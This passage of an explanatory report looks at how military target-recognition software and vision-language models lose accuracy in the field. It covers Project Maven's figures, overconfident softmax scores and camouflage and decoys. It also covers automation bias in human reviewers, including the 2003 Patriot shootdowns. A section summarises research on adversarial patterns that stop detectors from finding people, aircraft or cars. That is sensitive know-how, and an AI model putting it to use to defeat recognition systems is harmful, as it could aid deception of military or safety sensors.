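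The models dated from 2024 or earlier. When GPT-4o received a list of possible names and had to describe the vehicle before choosing one, it was right 74% of the time at 1,000 metres and 73% at 2,000 metres, but only 36% at 3,000 to 5,000 metres. Much of this drop may come from missing detail, which also limits human observers, so it isn't a measure of bias.

Models also had to name vehicles without a list to choose from. The researchers matched the models' answers to each type of vehicle by the most common word. A model that consistently used the same wrong name for a type could therefore score well, which makes these results less reliable than the ones with a list.

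One mistake does look like an effect of expectation. In a simulated desert scene with heavy rain, the best model labeled a tank "boat", citing a curved hull and the surrounding water. The model had misread the scene and then used its misreading as evidence for a label that would have made sense on a lake. However, this explanation may not show how the model reached its answer, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any label. Describing the vehicle first helped with a thermal image of an armoured personnel carrier, which the model had initially called a tank. Overall, the vision-language models improved on the detector's labels less with thermal images than with ordinary ones.

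There is even less evidence for radar. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) is a feasibility study in which researchers trained a model to describe the MSTAR vehicles. They left questions beyond its training to future work. They wrote the captions for each type of vehicle, not for each image. If such a model mistook a lorry for a tank, it could list features of the tank that nobody could find in the image. A commander might take the longer description for stronger evidence, although it would contain no more information than the label.

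Neither study altered a vehicle to contradict what a model had learned. The effect could be weaker for military vehicles, because a model has probably learned less about the wheels of a missile launcher than about the legs of a dog. It could also be stronger in blurred or thermal images, which provide less evidence against a wrong expectation. This matters in practice because the US military's Maven Smart System also uses Claude, a family of models included in several of these tests.

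### The resemblance to scenario fulfilment

Members of the Vincennes crew reported that an aircraft was descending while their radar measured a climb, and vision-language models report four legs when the picture shows five. In both cases, the correct information was available, but the answer contradicted it. Arkin hoped that a machine without fear could avoid scenario fulfilment, but such a machine can make a similar error.

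The causes are probably different. The crew formed their belief within minutes, during a gunfight and after a false report, while a model's expectation about dogs comes from its training, before anyone shows it a picture. The experiments with misleading numbers and labels are closer to what happened on Vincennes, because the wrong information comes with the task. The researchers in the model experiments also know exactly what each image contained, whereas Fogarty's team had to assess reports of a descent that may have begun with data from another aircraft.

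More time also affects people and models differently. The volunteers made far fewer mistakes when they could look for two seconds. In the models that reason before answering, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. The decline may be partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so it doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes errors.

Repeating a question also does little to catch a model's errors. When Vo and colleagues asked two models the same questions five times, each model gave its most frequent answer 93% of the time on average, but only 18% of the answers were correct. Asking a second model may not help much more, because the models in these tests tend to make the same mistake of giving the normal number.

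## How much accuracy do recognisers lose in the field?

Recognisers can lose more than half of their accuracy in conditions their developers didn't prepare them for. In the American programme Project Maven, models that were right about 70% of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30% of the time in the Philippines. Most public figures come from officials, manufacturers and journalists rather than published tests. They give a rough idea of how large the loss can be, but they don't predict it for a particular system.

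### What changes on the battlefield

Rain, fog and dust blur an optical image. Snow changes how the ground looks and covers parts of a vehicle, so a dark tank that a person can easily see may still look unlike any tank in the training images. In infrared, a vehicle whose engine has been off all night can be hard to distinguish from the ground because their temperatures are almost the same. In summer, leaves hide vehicles that would be in plain view in winter.

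A drone flying higher than the one that collected the training images records roofs and turrets instead of sides. In Shaya's radar experiments, described earlier, new scenes and new angles each reduced accuracy to about a quarter.

Vehicles also look different when crews turn the turret, open hatches, attach fuel drums or park behind walls. Zhou and colleagues expect a good radar recogniser to cope with changes in shape, partial cover and jamming. In Ukraine, Russian crews have built metal cages and sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, and older data sets don't contain the resulting outlines.

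A target fills fewer pixels when it is farther away. If each pixel of a satellite image covers a 30-centimetre square of ground, a tank 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide fills about 280 pixels. At 60 centimetres per pixel, it fills 70. Drones also compress their video before sending it, which removes fine detail, and jamming can remove whole frames. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that some naval drones have a single camera, and that one drop of sea spray can disrupt its tracking.

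Civilian researchers have measured some of these effects. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich added artificial fog, snow, blur, noise and compression to the photographs in a standard test. A widely used network's accuracy fell from about 76% to about 39%. Training on altered pictures helps, but mainly with the alterations the developers thought of. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of visual noise outperformed people on that kind but did very badly on others.

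In the field, several changes usually occur together. Suppose a recogniser is right 95% of the time on the test range, and that mud, a steeper viewing angle and compressed video each independently make a fifth of its correct answers wrong. Any one of these changes would reduce its accuracy to 76%, but all three together would reduce it to about 49%.

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

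The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The programme later produced the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other data and shows people possible targets. Much of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg and her later book. Articles that repeat her figures don't independently confirm them.

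Special forces in Somalia were the first to use the algorithms, in 2017. More than half of the detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the same book, adds that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

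The models improved in Afghanistan, then failed in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy there was 30% or lower. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or find objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so analysts couldn't use them to assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

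The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian column on its way to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them. The scores began to recover, although Manson did not say by how much. Retraining takes time and data. *Point, click, destroy* reports that one algorithm might need 10,000 correctly labelled images. An army has few such images of a new enemy's equipment in the first days of a war, when they would be most useful.

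For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that tested the Maven Smart System in its exercises, and the developers who worked with them. The soldiers had noticed that an algorithm became less accurate as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Probasco gives no percentages for the loss or the improvement.

The best-known figures compare Maven with people. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 report, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Other accounts of the Bloomberg report specify snow.

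It isn't clear what "60%" means. It could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 objects and missed 40, or that 60 of every 100 labels were correct and the other 40 were false alarms, in which case it may also have missed any number of objects. The summaries also don't establish that the analysts had the same images and the same amount of time as Maven. Manson says that Maven's team struggled to compare algorithms with people because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The 84% may therefore describe one unit's tests, and it would be unwise to treat the 24-point gap as a general difference between people and software.

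*Point, click, destroy* also reports ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, long after Maven was introduced in Ukraine. Suppose the software searches 100 square kilometres that contain 50 military vehicles and finds 30 of them. At that rate it would also produce 1,000 false detections, so only about 3% of its detections would be real vehicles, and a person would have to reject the rest.

Even so, the software can be useful because it searches quickly and can find things that people miss. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, while Maven needed less than a second when its team ran it on the same video. During a raid, an algorithm found somebody hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But these are individual successes, and nobody has published how often people found something that the software missed.

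### Official statements and makers' claims

In 2021, the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program that failed when developers switched sensors. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report by the news site Defense One, the developers first gave the program slanted views from one sensor, in which it had to find just one surface-to-surface missile. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the second sensor.

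The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. Simpson didn't say how many images the test included or how accurate the program had been before. He had little reason to exaggerate a failure of his own service's software, although he used the example to argue for better training data. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, attributes such brittleness to training data that come mostly from one viewpoint. According to the report, more varied data can be very hard to collect because armed forces may have many images of one type, such as overhead images, and very few of any other.

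In March 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets". He blamed camouflage. He didn't describe a test, but his estimate is somewhat more credible than an advertisement because it limits what he can claim for his own products. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company Military Times interviewed said a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

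Other makers are more optimistic. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* quotes the president of Shield AI, an American company, as saying that munitions using the company's software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. This hit rate depends on navigation and steering as well as recognition. If a person has already chosen the target, a weapon can reach it without recognising anything.

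A similar distinction applies to drones that resist jamming. The Kyiv Independent reports an unnamed source's claim that AI allows Ukrainian drones to strike within metres of their targets despite jamming. These drones follow a planned route by comparing the ground below them with stored terrain data. Their accuracy is a measure of how close they get to a planned position, and it would be just as high if the wrong object were there.

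| Date | System and measure | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Maven in Somalia, share of detections that were right | under half | Manson's book, in Kraus |
| 2021 | Experimental Air Force program with a new sensor and angle, share of correct answers | about 25% | Air Force general, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* |
| 2022 | Maven at the start of the war in Ukraine, detection scores | 10–30% | Manson, in The Wire China |
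| 2024 | Maven in tests, objects correctly identified | 60%; below 30% in adverse conditions | Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg, in Military Times |
| 2026 | Ukrainian automatic targeting, share of targets captured | less than half | Drone maker, in Military Times |
| 2026 | Munitions with Shield AI software, hit rate | 75% or more | Maker, in Aviation Week |

These percentages measure different things and don't form a trend. None comes from an independent test with published methods.

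More recent official statements don't show how much accuracy recognisers lose in the field. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software can distinguish objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but gives no figure with that claim. An 80% improvement that an NGA official described to The Cipher Brief was in processing speed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

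At sea, the Americans have tried to collect the data before a war. Since 2023 they have gathered a huge number of images of Chinese vessels, and they have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the algorithm's accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. She says that attempts to put such algorithms on the drones themselves have not been successful either, but she partly blames late deliveries, bureaucratic disputes and the difficulty of fitting software to many different aircraft.

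### Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

Simpson was more worried by the Air Force program's confidence than by its accuracy. The 90% in the story was the program's own estimate of how often it was right. Anyone who used that estimate as a probability would have started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an answer, which is 27 times higher than the 1 to 3 implied by its actual accuracy of 25%.

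A confidence threshold would not have removed the problem. If the average confidence was 90%, at least two thirds of the answers must have scored above 70%. Only a quarter of all answers were right, so most of the wrong ones would have passed a 70% threshold.

Part of the explanation lies in how many classifiers calculate confidence. The network first produces a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100%:

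confidence in a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose a recogniser gives a clear image raw scores of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank". The softmax function converts these scores into 94% confidence in "launcher". Now suppose an unfamiliar object scores 3, 0 and −1. Every score is lower because the object resembles all three classes less, but the differences between the scores are the same, so the confidence in "launcher" is still 94%. The percentage only compares the listed classes with one another, so it doesn't show whether the object resembles any of them.

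Unfamiliar images can even increase confidence. If an unusual input doubled the original scores to 10, 4 and 2, the confidence would rise to 99.7%. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network can produce confidence close to 100% for inputs far from its training data. The Air Force hasn't published the design of its program, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened there.

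Training tends to make a network overconfident. Developers reward the network for giving the right class a higher percentage, even after it already picks that class. The raw scores therefore tend to move further apart until the network gives the right class almost 100% on its training images. Developers can correct this with a separate set of images, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in that set. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating confidence while gradually altering the test data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the alterations increased, and good calibration on ordinary data did not guarantee good calibration on altered data.

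A recogniser's confidence often falls somewhat in unfamiliar conditions, so it has some use, but it falls much less than accuracy does. An operator who sees a slightly lower confidence score may conclude that conditions are only slightly worse.

Simpson was only partly right to blame the false confidence on the training data the Air Force had supplied rather than on the algorithm. Near-vertical images of missiles would probably have raised the 25% accuracy, but the same formula could produce equally misleading confidence scores the next time a sensor changed.

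### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike weather, an enemy can look for the changes to an image that do the most harm. Camouflage lowers the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings and breaks up its outline. Armies were using nets and branches to hide vehicles from human observers long before recognition software existed. A person who can't make out the vehicle may still notice its tracks or a suspiciously regular bush, but a classifier uses such cues only if it learned to in training. Matviyuk gave no figure for how many of the same camouflaged targets a human operator would find, so his estimate doesn't show that people do better.

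In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial in which software missed people whom a human would almost certainly have noticed. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot's recognition system on Marines walking around it. They then asked eight Marines to approach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, apparently because it had learned to recognise only people who were walking. This is an anecdote about one early system. Engineers could have added somersaults to the training data afterwards, but they would still have had to guess what the next group of Marines would try.

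Decoys exploit the opposite error, the false alarm. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The claim comes from one side in the war, but if it is true, the copies deceived Russian drone operators who were looking for valuable targets and saw objects of the right shape.

Decoys also misled trained people in the Kosovo war of 1999, though the extent is disputed. Newsweek reported in 2000 that American investigators on the ground had confirmed 14 destroyed tanks, against an initial claim of about 120. NATO's later count was 93. The figure of 14 doesn't isolate the effect of decoys, because pilots can also miss a real tank or attack a wreck twice, and the Yugoslav army could have removed damaged vehicles.

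Decoys reduce the value of a recogniser even when it works as its developers intended. Suppose an army has 20 launchers and puts out 40 good copies. If a recogniser detects everything shaped like a launcher, and nothing else, only a third of its detections will be real launchers. A sensor that measures something the copies lack, such as engine heat, can tell the two apart. But the decoy's maker can add a heater, and the recogniser's developers may have no images of heated decoys.

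### Patterns made to mislead classifiers

Researchers can also calculate patterns that push a classifier's scores in a chosen direction. These adversarial patterns exploit the features that a particular network has learned, which may differ from the features people use. They don't need to hide the object or imitate another one.

In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues tested a pattern the size of a small poster, designed to hide the person carrying it from a common detector. When they digitally added it to photographs, the detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. In 2020, researchers at the Dutch institute TNO and their partners applied the idea to aerial images of large military aircraft. They reported that a pattern covering a small part of an aircraft could prevent the software from detecting it.

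These patterns usually work less well on real objects than in edited images. Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2020) designed one for a T-shirt, which changes shape as its wearer moves. It defeated a detector in 74% of cases when they added it to images by computer, and in 57% when people wore the shirt. An earlier method reached only 18% in the physical test. Sunlight, distance, folds in the fabric and the limits of printing all change how the pattern appears on camera. Zuxuan Wu and colleagues (2020) found that patterns also tended to work less well against detectors they weren't designed for. An enemy who doesn't know which recogniser a drone carries therefore has a harder task than these researchers had.

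There is less evidence for overhead images. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on and around real cars, photographed them from overhead and found that the patterns significantly reduced a detector's performance. The cars were civilian, and the researchers knew which detector they were trying to fool. The result makes it plausible that such patterns could work against military drones, but it doesn't provide a success rate against unknown software in bad weather at a range of several kilometres.

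People are much harder to fool in this way. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that subtle adversarial changes to photographs influenced volunteers who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second, but with more time people usually recognise the object easily. Many of the printed patterns are also brightly coloured, so a soldier carrying one to hide from a drone's software could become more visible to a human sentry.

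Having a person check the software's alerts offers little protection against a pattern or net that prevents detection, because the operator receives no alert and can find the target only by searching the images independently of the software. A decoy at least produces an alert that the operator can examine.

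## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they accept many they could have caught and reject some correct answers. In one simulated drone task, volunteers reversed their judgement in more than half of the cases where a robot's answer differed from theirs, although the robot's answers were random. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had labelled as missiles.

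### How review changes the error rate

Suppose a recogniser labels vehicles and a person approves or rejects each label. A wrong label survives only if the recogniser produces it and the reviewer accepts it:

wrong labels after review = recogniser's error rate × chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong label

If 10% of the recogniser's labels are wrong and the reviewer accepts 60% of those, then 6% of all labels are errors the reviewer accepted.

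Reviewers also reject correct labels. In this example 90% of the labels are correct, and a reviewer who rejects one in twenty of them adds errors on another 4.5% of all labels. The total error rate is then 10.5%, slightly higher than the recogniser's 10% alone.

The number of labels a reviewer approves is a poor measure of how many errors he catches. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong and he approves 95, the five he rejects could include half of the errors or none.

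The number of errors left after review also depends on which images the recogniser gets wrong. Suppose 8 of its 10 errors are on blurred images, where the reviewer accepts 75% of wrong labels, and 2 are on clear images, where he accepts 10%. About 6 errors remain after review, whereas someone who had tested the reviewer only on clear images would have expected 1.

### Why people accept bad advice and refuse good advice

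Automation bias is the undue acceptance of a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated errors of omission in a simulated flight task in 1999. Students with an automated monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without one missed 3%.

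One reason people miss the machine's mistakes is that they trust it, usually because it has worked well before. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate recogniser can therefore make its reviewer less likely to catch errors. Suppose the recogniser's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the reviewer now accepts 80% of wrong labels instead of 40%. The share of all labels that are wrong and accepted falls from 4% to 1.6%, but it would have fallen to 0.8% if the reviewer still accepted only 40% of wrong labels.

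Workload and time pressure make checking harder. A reviewer who receives 200 labels an hour has 18 seconds for each, compared with six minutes if he receives 10. He may have to choose which labels to check, and he may be tempted to rely on the machine's confidence score, which can stay high when accuracy falls.

An operator may also accept a wrong label because his screen shows coarser images than the software received, and he sees no reason to object. If he is right 60% of the time on such images and knows that the software is right 90% of the time, he should usually defer to it. Deference becomes automation bias when he ignores a clear picture or a friendly transponder's reply that contradicts the label.

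The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement. They may do so because they have seen the machine fail, have received too many false alarms or are too sure of themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as an example, stating that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The investigation described earlier doesn't support that account, since crew members had assigned the aircraft's identity themselves.

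Trust also depends on the machine's task. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants who received moral advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. One considered it useful for intelligence but not for advice. These are written comments, so they don't show how the same people would treat a label on a radar screen. But a person could plausibly reject a machine's advice on whether to fire and still accept its identification of the target.

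### Camouflaged soldiers and silent transponders

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues tested aids for finding camouflaged soldiers. In three experiments published in 2002, nearly 275 Cameron University students looked at slides of Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and decided whether a soldier was hidden in each. The students said they expected an automated aid to do better than a human one. But they tended to rely on themselves, and they neglected good advice from the automated aid more than good advice from a person. The researchers suggested that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so they notice and remember a machine's errors.

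In a second series, published in 2003, students trusted the aid at first but lost trust after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, students trusted and relied on it more again, even when that wasn't warranted. An explanation can therefore make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. The participants were students looking at still pictures, with no lives at stake.

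Combat-identification aids raise a different problem because they can identify friends but not enemies. When a soldier points one at a friendly soldier, the friend's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the device can only show "unknown", because the figure may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. If a soldier queried 50 enemies and 950 friends, and one friendly transponder in twenty was broken, the device would show "unknown" for all 50 enemies and about 48 friends, so only about half of the "unknown" results would be enemies.

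Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested 24 people with an aid of this kind in a simulation study published in 2009. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability themselves. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people sometimes misplace their trust because they don't know how reliable the aid is. An army could tell them if it had measured the aid's reliability in the conditions of use.

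### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

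People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated probability of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got all five practice questions right changed their answers 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so over 25% of the time.

Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. The average participant had scored only 53% during practice, barely better than guessing, and so had little reason to stick to a first answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who takes a machine's advice than of how often that advice would mislead a competent operator.

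Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to behave differently from the public in this task. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that 8% of cadets and 18% of the public changed to the wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

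The paper's headline rates of automation bias are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because the denominator is all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. It also reports algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. If only half of the advice was right, both groups would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. But the figures probably include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change, so they don't show how often participants refused good advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

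The cadets' lower error rate may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison can't show this. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when more people had used AI. They were volunteers from a single course, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. They were also more accurate in practice (77% against 52%), although the statistical adjustment should remove part of that difference.

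Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the matched public made almost no distinction. The two kinds of adviser were equally unreliable in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a description that didn't predict accuracy. Giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible if the tests were relevant, but an operator could repeat the cadets' mistake with a recogniser that had passed extensive tests in another climate.

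### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the task depend on memory. They reminded volunteers that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight greyscale images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteers answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

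The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed with volunteers, they still reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants).

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first answer | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
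| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after disagreement | 62% | 67% |
| Identifications kept after agreement | 99% | 98% |

The 41% accuracy is worse than guessing because most volunteers followed a robot that was usually wrong. Volunteers were right about two times in three at first, so a robot that contradicted them was wrong equally often. The robot's appearance mattered little. A machine that only displayed text changed people's minds in 65% of cases, compared with 68% for a humanoid that spoke and gestured.

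Volunteers didn't follow the robot blindly. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", and they kept their answers more often when they had been confident. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believed the robot was more able had a reason to follow it, and nobody received feedback that would have corrected that belief. The experiment mainly shows how readily people assume that an unfamiliar machine is competent. It doesn't show whether they would stop trusting the machine if they could see its errors, as Dzindolet's students often did.

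Holbrook and colleagues say that the task doesn't resemble military target identification and that they didn't test people with relevant expertise. People also can't check their memory of a symbol, whereas an analyst can look at an image again. In the easier aircraft rounds, where people could compare the picture with a guide, they accepted wrong advice much less often. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of checking, but their results are consistent with people deferring most when they can't verify an answer.

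### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries in the invasion of Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded.

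On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The aircraft's transponder for identifying it as friendly had failed without the airmen's knowledge. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, one minute's flying time, when it began a rapid descent. The battery's software displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the radar. The British Ministry of Defence says in its accident summary that the Patriot crew queried the transponder, received no reply and fired in accordance with their rules.

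FlightGlobal reported that the battery was working alone because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the region, and that its operators were newly trained. A minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists the failed transponder and the system's wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles among the contributory factors. The wide criteria were an error in the recogniser's rules, because people had defined a missile so broadly that a descending jet could qualify.

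On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook it for an Iraqi missile. As with the crew of Vincennes, their agreement is weaker evidence if they relied on shared reports.

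In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, describes how the crews had learned to trust the system. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully correct the fault, and the crews' training didn't cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, its organisational culture emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions.

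Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. A missile symbol on the screen therefore matched what they had trained for.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With that many flights, a system that wrongly engaged one in 20,000 would shoot down about two friendly aircraft. Patriot units shot down two, which made up 18% of the 11 American engagements. Many flights never came near a battery, so the error rate for those that did must have been higher.

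The missing transponder reply was weak evidence when the odds of a missile were so low. If one friendly aircraft in twenty failed to answer and missiles never answered, a missing reply would multiply the odds of a missile by 20, from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 200. The Defense Science Board says that the military transponder system performed very poorly in the campaign, as it had in many training exercises. The Tornado's descent and direction also pointed to a missile, but the software had already used them to choose its label, so they did not independently confirm it.

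Hawley attributes the shootdowns to automation bias. That explanation fits the crews' training, but the Tornado case is less clear. The crew did query the aircraft, but they had about a minute to decide, no adequate link to a headquarters and little evidence that contradicted the system's label. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence. Hawley also warns against putting too much blame on the operators, since designers, trainers and commanders had made the decisive choices years earlier.

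The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the transponder system, sharing tracks better between air-defence units, giving operators more control and setting up protected corridors for returning aircraft. A fuller version of its report, which Hawley quotes, also called for exercises with confusing situations and unannounced surprises. Hawley's team asked for crews with more expertise and for procedures that would make soldiers the real decision-makers. The Army's inquiry had called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

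More human control would reduce errors only if crews also received this training and information. A crew that just had to press another button would still accept the same wrong labels, and a crew that distrusted every label could let a real missile through. The Defense Science Board accepted that the largely automatic design would be needed in a heavy missile attack. Operators would have the difficult task of switching between trusting the software in such an attack and questioning it when almost everything in the air was friendly.

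### Do the two biases cancel out?

Whether human and machine errors cancel depends on how often both make the same mistake, and on whether the operator can tell who is right when they disagree. Suppose an operator alone is wrong 30% of the time and a recogniser 20% of the time. There are only two possible answers, and the operator always keeps an answer that the recogniser confirms. The table gives the share of final answers that are wrong:

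| Cases in which both are wrong | Operator changes to the recogniser's answer in 60% of disagreements, whoever is right | Operator changes in 80% of disagreements when the recogniser is right and 30% when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 12% |
| 6% (independent errors) | 24% | 15% |
| 15% (mostly shared errors) | 24% | 19.5% |

An operator who can't tell whether his own answer or the recogniser's is better ends up with an average of their error rates, weighted by how often he changes his mind. He would do better to follow the recogniser every time. An operator who can often tell does better than either would alone, but this advantage almost disappears when the two share most of their mistakes. A recogniser whose weaknesses differ from the operator's can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that shares them.

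When the machine confirms what an operator already thinks, the operator almost never reconsiders. Holbrook's volunteers kept 98–99% of their answers after the robot agreed, and those who kept them became about 16 percentage points more confident. The robot's agreement was random, so it should not have affected their confidence. A real recogniser's agreement deserves some weight, but less if both answers come from the same briefing or the same misleading shape. Patriot crews had prepared for missiles for years, so a missile label on their screens confirmed what they already expected.

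When the machine's label differs from an operator's own judgment, he at least has a reason to look again. He may then correct his own mistake or abandon a correct answer, depending on what else he can check. An operator who strongly expects an attack may accept the label "fighter" at once but demand proof for "airliner".

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this kind of selective acceptance in Dutch public administration, in experiments published in 2023. In one with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect didn't appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. A scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had broken shortly before, and the researchers think it may have made the officials more careful. The evidence is mixed, and decisions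 about teachers or benefit claims differ greatly from decisions about radar contacts.

Operators can also pick up a machine's bias. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified images with the help of an AI that made a systematic error. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI kept making the error after they lost its help, and extended it to ambiguous images. An operator who has worked with a biased recogniser for months may therefore be a poor independent check on it, even if he answers before seeing its label.

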